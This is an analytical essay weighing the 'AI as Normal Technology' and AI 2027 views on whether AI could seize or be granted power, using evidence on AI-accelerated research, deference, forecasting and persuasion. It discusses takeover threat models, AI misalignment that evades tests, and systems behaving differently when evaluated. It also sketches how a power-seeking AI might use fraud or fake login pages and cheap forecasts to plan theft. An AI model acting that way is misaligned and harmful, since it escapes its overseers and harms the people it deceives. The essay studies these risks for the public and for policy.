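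Control also lasts only as long as people choose to keep it. In 2025 Narayanan was not sure that companies effectively run by AI would be a safety risk. But in his July 2026 conference address, published by AI as Normal Technology, he said that if AI owned and ran companies and hired and fired people, the consequences for human dignity and democratic government would be catastrophic whether or not the AI was aligned. He said that people who regard this future as inevitable, and hope that alignment will make it safe, seemed to him to be "against safety".

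He said preventing that future would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. This is less comforting than the guide's statement that control doesn't seem particularly hard. Both can be true if the technical methods are easy but persuading everyone to use them is difficult. But then the safety argument partly depends on institutions making good choices under competitive pressure, which many of its critics doubt they will do. In September 2026 Narayanan also said control could break down if AI research were fully automated, with no step needing a person. He thinks regulating such automation would be better than limiting computing power.

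### Would there be a warning?

If downstream defences turned out to be too weak, people would need to learn this in time to try something else. Cotra suggested to Narayanan that he was assuming there would be a clear warning before it was too late, and he agreed. He said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement. He expects progress to be continuous enough to provide a warning, both by default and through people's choices, and thinks policy would be in a very bad position otherwise.

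Past technologies support the default. But the AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, so the two sides don't disagree about continuity. It compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The important question is how long people have between the warning and the danger.

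If dangerous capability could be measured on a single scale, and people noticed the problem when AI had reached an eighth of the catastrophic level, capability would have to double three more times to reach that level. People would have three years to prepare if it doubled every year, but only three months if it doubled every month. Both paths are continuous, but Cotra is worried about dangers that could take years to prepare for, so three months would be little help.

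Better measurement would give earlier warning. Narayanan and Kapoor have been working on this since at least 2025, when they announced plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system. It would show when agents had become capable enough to have transformative effects in a particular field. Their new organisation, STABL, plans regular tests of how well AI can do long, open-ended work.

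Cotra proposed measuring what happens inside AI companies, including how much authority they give their own systems. Narayanan called this a way to achieve continuity and strongly supported it, partly because it would restrict companies much less than a ban on open models. Such measurement is probably his best answer to her fear that companies will concentrate on their own research and release little. He thought that outcome unlikely anyway, because he believes AI systems have to learn much of what they need through real-world use.

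However, measurement makes progress more visible but does not slow it. It helps only if companies disclose what they find, someone has decided in advance what to do about it, and the systems do not behave differently during tests. Cotra doubted that she would get as much access as she wanted. The public got a warning from the July incident within days, partly because the models attacked another company, which reported it. If the models had stayed on OpenAI's own computers, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to disclose what happened.

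Narayanan's remaining reason, which underlies his comparison with an alien landing, is his and Kapoor's view that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He pointed to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He considered it relatively weak, but it still provoked a strong reaction from companies protecting their interests and from scholars who objected on principle.

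This is a good argument about legitimacy, but a danger can be real even if no government could have justified acting against it in time. The comparison with aliens is also unfair in one respect, because leading AI companies openly plan to automate their own research, while nobody has announced a plan to bring aliens to Earth. AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the same standard to the harms that concern them most. They want governments to take seriously the possibility that AI might erode social trust, for example, even though nobody has a precise model of how that would happen.

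Cotra was unsure whether to restrict open models. She thought that if AI passed her imagined smallpox test in 2027, people might wish they had restricted open models in 2025. But she also thought that open models had huge benefits, including for safety research, and called the question "very confusing". Narayanan agreed that being able to stop models from spreading would be valuable, but thought the case for restrictions would need much more evidence.

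### The joint statement of November 2025

At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then worked with the two camps to draft a statement of what they agreed on, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

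Both camps agreed on several points that bear directly on whether AI could seize power. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect, so people should not rely on alignment as the last or only defence. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, in which they include data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. Finally, they agreed that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret.

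Both sides made substantial concessions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment speculative, accepted that AI systems normally have undetected misalignment. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI, or shortly before it, and that its spread through the economy is generally good, partly because it helps defenders prepare.

If companies and governments followed the statement's advice, most of the takeover in *AI 2027* could not happen as described. OpenBrain could not let Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, and the government could not hand over military and economic decisions to Agent-5. An AI system that wanted power would have to take it. The statement therefore narrows the dispute over granted authority much more than the dispute over seizure, where the two camps still disagree about how long control could last. Even on granted authority,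 the agreement covers only current AI, and the *AI 2027* camp thinks it may make sense to give AI important responsibilities later, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or under adequate control.

The dispute over warning is also narrower. Both camps want developers to publish information about their latest capabilities, control methods and any safety incidents, and want governments to watch for secret leaps in capability. They can support the same transparency rules even if they disagree about what those rules would reveal.

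Perhaps the most useful point of agreement is that Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal technology view will have failed or will no longer be useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The difference between these forecasts is fairly clear, and time will resolve it.

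The arrival of strong AGI may resolve the disagreement too late to help, since strong AGI is what people would have needed to prepare for. The camps might also disagree about whether it had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and think nobody can build it in a laboratory without long experience of the outside world. If a system outperformed top experts on every internal test, *AI 2027* might count it as strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor might wait to see how it coped outside the laboratory.

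## Whether a few fast adopters would be enough

An AI system could gain power without seizing it if a few powerful organisations gave it enough authority. Each grant would be open and lawful, as when a finance director raises a payment limit, but most people would have no more say in it than if the AI had seized power. A country where AI assists only one work hour in sixteen could still contain a company, a ministry or an army that lets AI run most of its affairs.

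### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project says that the boldest adopters will set the pace, by which it means AI companies, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. It accepts that some organisations will resist AI for as long as they can, just as some government archives still resist computers. But it thinks this matters little when more powerful people adopt the technology, as did the politician several levels above the archivist who won office by being good at Twitter.

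AI companies are the most important of the three in this argument. They face little regulation, their staff are unusually skilled with AI, and they can use a model as soon as it is ready. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that its use to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI. The AI Futures Project expects this research to produce extremely capable systems in a fairly short time. An AI company could then use those systems to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

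However, a bold adopter is dangerous only if it has a lot of power to hand over. The social media site X released an untested version of Grok, but the chatbot controlled little besides its own posts. AI companies are bold and have money, chips and political influence, but they don't command armies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's boldness leads to catastrophe only because the government and the armed forces follow its example.

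The AI Futures Project gives two figures, both from 2025, as evidence that a few fast adopters might be enough. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department also signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. These figures show that governments are willing to use AI and pay for it, but not that they let it decide anything. An official who uses a chatbot every day to tidy up letters gives it no authority, while a minister's adviser who asks it once for a list of policy options may give it some influence without anyone recording it.

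### What the exclusion of military AI leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they have no worked-out answer for armies, one of these three adopters. Their usual reasons for expecting people to keep control don't easily apply to an army, which has no customers to lose and no outside regulator that can take away its licence. An army may also keep its failures secret, which prevents others from learning from them.

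It is also harder for an army than for a company to extend trust in stages. A company can let a payments system handle small invoices for a year before giving it large ones. An army can test a system in exercises, but the first realistic trial may be a war against an enemy trying to fool it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that commanders want control even more than companies do, because a weapon that ignores orders is useless to them. Armed forces also had strict rules about who may fire which weapons long before they had computers. This seems right in peacetime, but commanders might stop insisting on human approval if an enemy's system could act faster without it, and each side might loosen its rules because it feared that the other already had.

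### Effects that arrive late and together

Cotra's version of the argument can begin with AI companies alone, because she fears that they will use AI mainly for their own research. In her debate with Narayanan, she described AI's effects in that case as "really back-loaded".

Usually the public meets a new model soon after its developer finishes it. People discover its faults, criminals try to misuse it, and other companies improve their defences. If a developer instead kept three models in a row to itself and used each mainly to build the next, outsiders would go directly from the model before those three to the one after them. Progress inside the company might be quite smooth, but everyone else would face several years of change at once. This is why both camps later warned about rapid progress in secret.

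Cotra thought companies were heading straight for a system that is very general, learns new tasks from few examples and is as robust as a person, and that they might train it almost entirely on simulations and their own internal work. Narayanan agreed that this was a key disagreement. He predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually whatever happened inside AI companies, though he said that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be evidence against his view. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can't easily test for such generalisation. They can't tell whether a model has transferred a skill to a new kind of task unless they know what it was trained on, and developers don't tell them.

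By late 2026 companies were clearly making their AI available to others. Google alone released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. But developers also used more advanced models internally. When METR, the evaluation organisation, studied Anthropic's progress, it dated some models by when most employees got access, because Anthropic never released them. The gap that worries Cotra therefore exists, although nothing published so far suggests it is as long as several years.

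### When faster research becomes a loop

The argument about AI companies depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. AI can speed up research a great deal without producing a self-sustaining loop, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

Suppose that each new generation of AI makes research *s* times as fast, but the next generation takes *d* times as much research to build. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last. If AI doubles the speed of research and the research needed grows by half, the ratio is 0.75. Progress accelerates, and a first generation that took 12 months leads to a second in 9 months and a third in just under 7. If the research needed triples each time, the ratio is 1.5. Progress then slows even though AI still doubles the speed of research, and the three generations take 12, 18 and 27 months.

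In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Answering that question takes evidence over several generations, not just a measurement of *s*, but the companies' figures mostly cover about a year.

### Google's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also reported that AI was automating some components of research but that humans remained involved. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model, which can take almost as long as before even if one step becomes much faster.

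Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

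The 88% measures whether humans were involved, not how much of the work they did. An engineer counts as contributing to a change even if they corrected one line in a thousand or only told the AI what to build. The figure is good evidence that people are still involved, but it doesn't show how much they understand or whether they could refuse what the AI proposes. The capability index is better evidence about acceleration because it measures results.

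In an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he meant that AI systems helped researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. He didn't claim that the process ran by itself, and he said that humans would keep overseeing it.

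Both accounts can be true. Kavukcuoglu was using "recursive self-improvement" for any substantial AI help in building the next AI, while the October report was about whether such help had sped up the whole process. The lab's practice may also have changed in the six weeks between them, though that is a short time. A company has some reason to conclude in a safety report that a danger has not arrived, and an executive has some reason to suggest momentum in an interview. The October finding deserves more weight because it concerns a measured trend. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress, particularly because the models made different trade-offs between speed and depth.

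### Anthropic at twice its old pace

Outside evaluators found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

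The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, so it may not reflect progress on messier work.

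METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it called the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-off benefit from the same kind of training a year later. This explanation fits the fact that each company sped up once and that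 the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. If it is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly where it is, whereas the pace should rise again if a loop has begun.

Employees' own impressions were much more dramatic. In informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole became only about twice as fast, and simple arithmetic shows how both could be true. If AI makes a share *p* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

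1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/12).

The speed-up equals 2 when *p* is about 55%. Even if AI then did that 55% instantly, the speed-up would reach only 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as before. For example, a researcher might set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for a training run.

This limit is real, but *p* can grow as AI takes over more of the steps. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

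The assessment also shows how late outsiders can learn of a change. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public read this on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution against a race, but it also makes it harder for the public to tell how fast AI development is speeding up.

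### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, called a token. The developer then tests the model on text it has not seen and records the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over those tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

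OpenAI measured 13 of its models this way, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead. Cotra, who has joined METR since her debate with Narayanan, is both an analyst of this evidence and a party to the dispute.

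A great advantage of the measure over a benchmark is that a model can't reach the top of the scale. But it misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

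The loss is therefore a poor measure of progress before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which came nearly three years earlier, but had a similar loss. The "seven times" figure compares 2026 with years when OpenAI made most of its progress in ways that didn't lower the loss. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. That can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier decline look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test text was small.

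Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. This would explain the timing without a feedback loop. If it is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

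Broader measures of capability didn't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, from a 5 December note, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so better prediction need not translate directly into higher scores.

Together, these measurements make it likely that AI is helping its developers build better AI faster, most clearly at Anthropic, but they don't establish a self-sustaining loop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. He also proposed that developers agree on limits on loss and cross each one only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring their systems. He would have little reason to propose this if he expected AI progress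 to stay gradual for decades.

### Limits that better design cannot remove

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer does not depend on which of these explanations is right. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that limits outside the AI system apply even to AI that improves itself. A better model still needs someone's permission to sign contracts, command troops or try a drug on patients.

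The reply works well against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough would immediately transform the economy. It works less well for research inside AI companies, where some of the limits are technical. For example, a better design can ease a shortage of chips by getting more out of the same ones. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

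Authority is an outside limit in a stricter sense, since no change to a model's design creates it. But a fast adopter is, by definition, an organisation willing to relax that limit. If a defence ministry lets a system approve its own operations, the limit disappears without the system overcoming anything. The AI Futures Project adds that a capable enough system could influence the decision. The reply therefore shows that an AI system can't gain power through self-improvement alone, but it can't show that a company or government would refuse to give the system whatever else it needs.

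Narayanan returned to the subject in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026, arguing that the normal technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he wasn't very worried about it. In his summary in AI as Normal Technology, he wrote that no milestone companies might reach in the laboratory "will suddenly put us all out of work".

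This position is more qualified than the guide's, where the thesis held even if AI improved itself. The two are consistent if Narayanan means that the framework covers gradual self-improvement but not a sudden jump. But then the framework can't be used to show that a sudden jump won't happen. He and Kapoor have separate reasons for doubting that it will, including that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expect automation to increase gradually.

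His point about work is also easier to defend than a point about power would be, because Cotra distinguishes the last adopter from the first dangerous case. A laboratory milestone could leave almost every job intact and still give one company a system it was willing to hand its most important decisions to.

The philosopher and blogger Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, and its effects more gradual, than people who expect superintelligence soon believe. They don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. He points out that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time had been doubling every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024, which raises yearly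 growth from about threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. The fast-adopter argument, though, depends mostly on speed. If AI companies, governments and armed forces have decades to decide what to hand over to AI, they can find out what went wrong with earlier handovers before they make larger ones.

### The deference test

Narayanan told Cotra that his views would change substantially if AI companies were letting their own systems handle procurement and move significant money. The test she described also included AI systems rapidly gaining deference across broad areas and working at the level of a team leader. The evidence would come from the companies' own randomised productivity trials, logs and staff surveys.

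Companies have come closest to this in programming. Ortiz, in *Recursive R&D Atlas*, cites Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged into its working software. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's notes that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output.

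Deferring to Claude means letting it make decisions, though, not just write code. An engineer who reads its code and rejects half of it has not deferred. But if the same engineers spend the same hours reviewing eight times as much code, they have an eighth of the time for each line, and approval could become a formality. Google's figure of 88% suggests that its engineers had not yet stepped back that far in October, although about one change in eight needed no human to steer it or contribute.

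There are early signs of deference in research. Anthropic's staff told METR about more autonomous AI work in some parts of model training, although most of what METR described was AI helping people. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources that Google uses to develop new Gemini models. Because computing is so expensive for an AI company, this resembles moving significant money. How much it matters depends on whether the agents only schedule experiments within a fixed allowance, like a payments system with a low limit, or decide which projects get computing power, which would give them some of the authority of a research director. The article does not give these details.

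Judging by the published evidence, procurement and team leadership are further off. Current practice therefore meets part of the test in programming, perhaps a little of it in research, and no visible part of it in running the companies. It is reasonable for Narayanan to say that the test hasn't been met, and for Cotra to answer that the first signs appeared where she expected them and within eighteen months of the conversation.

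She had also doubted that anyone would get the access to a company's internal information that the test requires. METR got some of it at Anthropic, where it saw internal training data and scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic could decline METR's requests, METR never tried the unreleased models itself, and the figures on staff productivity came from emoji votes on Slack instead of randomised trials.

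## Whether AI can far outperform people who use AI

Faster research inside AI companies would make a seizure of power more likely to succeed only if it led to systems that other people could not match. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because people gain from better AI too. If a bank's security staff, working with AI, are about as capable as any AI acting alone, a system that tries to break into the bank faces equally capable opponents who also have the bank's money, legal authority and physical control of its computers. If AI acting alone can far outperform the staff, these advantages may not be enough to keep it out.

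### Ability that includes tools

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of intelligence as a scale on which AI passes humans as humans once passed other animals. People today are biologically almost the same as people who lived before modern technology, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this difference to knowledge and tools, and they count AI among the tools. They conclude that it means little to call AI more intelligent than people who can use AI.

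"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that people are slow. At chess, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play whatever the program recommends. But the paper argues that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part with a narrow tool and leave people in charge of the whole system.

### Error that no skill removes

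Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform many other tasks about as well as anyone could. These tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves.

Forecasting shows how this works. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the available evidence supports a probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

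(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second part remains even for a perfect forecaster. If *q* is 70%, someone who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.21, which extra computing power can't reduce.

New information can lower the best possible average score. Suppose a poll has a two-in-three chance of revealing that the probability is really 90%, and a one-in-three chance of revealing that it is 30%. The best possible average score then falls from 0.21 to 0.13. An AI could therefore outperform people by finding information they miss, even if it reasoned no better than they do.

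Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for people with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience, so "meaningfully" has no agreed threshold.

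### Why the limit would be at the human level

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think that people have reached the limit. The best forecaster in a city of a million will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred. Methods also improve. In 1980 an observer might have thought professional pundits were the limit. By 2010 the best were individual superforecasters, whom the political scientist Philip Tetlock had identified by their exceptional records, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. The group compares assuming that today's best is the maximum to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. It adds that evolution on the African savannah did not particularly select for skill at forecasting contests. It concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since the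 room for improvement may be small.

In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the point about evolution rests on a misreading, because they had already rejected a biological account of human ability. They do not think a savannah dweller brought to the present could predict an election. They also said that irreducible error isn't fixed, since better polls and training can lower it, and AI may help with both. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, gives no decisive advantage to whoever can do the most computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy possible.

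This deals with the argument from evolution. The history of forecasting is a bigger problem for "AI as Normal Technology", because better methods kept passing what had looked like the limit, and its answer doesn't show that the present method is the last. But the paper's prediction could still hold if people can adopt the next method too. The prediction is about the gap between AI and people with tools, which researchers can measure.

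### Bots against professional forecasters

The most direct measurements come from Metaculus tournaments that pit AI forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional forecasters. The questions concern events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then combined the ten bots that had done best on the other questions into one team and the ten professionals into another. For yes-or-no questions, it used the median of each team's forecasts.

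*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season in which the two teams met. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
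| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than nine times in ten. That doesn't prove they are equal. The spring result was similar, and its margin of error allowed for a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals or more than 2 for the bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but nine of the ten had done so in the spring.

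ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows similar results, with more caveats. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. But the institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it relied on a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions.

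*Not So Fast* is a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work. It points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. It also cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that the model was mostly copying them. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were given. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median. If a forecaster can score that well by copying the price, this half of the benchmark can't show much about who has better judgement.

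Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are sound. They apply much less to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals make new forecasts and work as a team, at least in that Metaculus combines their answers. One weakness of those tournaments as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is that the questions range from elections to how many cars Tesla will deliver, so the overall score doesn't show how the bots did on geopolitics.

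The forecasting prediction has therefore survived so far, because nobody has shown that AI meaningfully outperforms a trained team. But the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year, faster than many forecasters expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, calls forecasting "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then levels off, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for a while. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. Two seasons with a gap near zero are consistent with both possibilities.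 Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

Even when AI and human forecasters are equally accurate, AI is faster. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander got a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8. Narayanan and Kapoor say that speed is irrelevant in most areas. It may be irrelevant for a single forecast, but a system planning a theft could use cheap forecasts to compare hundreds of plans while a human team was still working on its first.

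### Changed opinions and costly actions

Evidence about persuasion is harder to interpret. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters more often than not when it had personal information about its opponent, which is impressive for a model that is now old. But people lose nothing by changing their stated opinion at the end of a debate, whereas the prediction is about whether they will act against their own interest, which is much harder to measure.

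In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, researchers only asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, agreeing had a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without an AI's encouragement, so even that test is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The researchers acknowledged this limitation.

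Outside the laboratory, people have linked conversations with chatbots to several suicides, including that of a 14-year-old. These cases give strong reasons for concern about how chatbots affect vulnerable people, but they can't show how much the chatbots contributed or how chatbots compare with trained human persuaders. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that most observers did not expect the harm from chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. They also note that the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted has not happened.

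A proper test would randomly assign people to a trained persuader or an AI and compare how many in each group did something seriously against their interest. Researchers could ethically do this only with small stakes, so the prediction may remain unsettled for a long time. The AI Futures Project doubts the prediction, again because what people have seen needn't be the limit of what is possible. It suggests that someone who knew only their own village could not have predicted a politician as charismatic as Ronald Reagan.

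The prediction could be right and still offer little protection, because an AI system seeking power would rarely need people to knowingly act against their own interest. A landlord who rents it a server room for a fair price is better off. An accounts clerk who types a password into a fake login page thinks they are doing their job. Human fraudsters already deceive people this way, and an AI that was no better at it could try far more often. If one target in a thousand falls for a fraud, a person who approaches 20 targets a day would succeed about once every 50 days, while an AI that approaches 10,000 a day would succeed about ten times a day.

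### Is mathematics like chess?

Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions are part of a wider claim that there are few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. Mathematics quickly became one of them in 2026. In June the best AI model in a demanding test called First Proof scored 6 out of 10, still below the level of top mathematicians (Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). In July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous algebra problem that had been open for decades.

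OpenAI then announced solutions to ten problems. Nobody had improved the main result on any of them for at least a decade, and OpenAI said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. On 6 October OpenAI released more than seven hundred mathematical papers. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Many had regarded it as the most important open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Lin Lin writes that these systems now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived, and asks why mathematics should have been different from chess and Go (Lin 2026, in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*).

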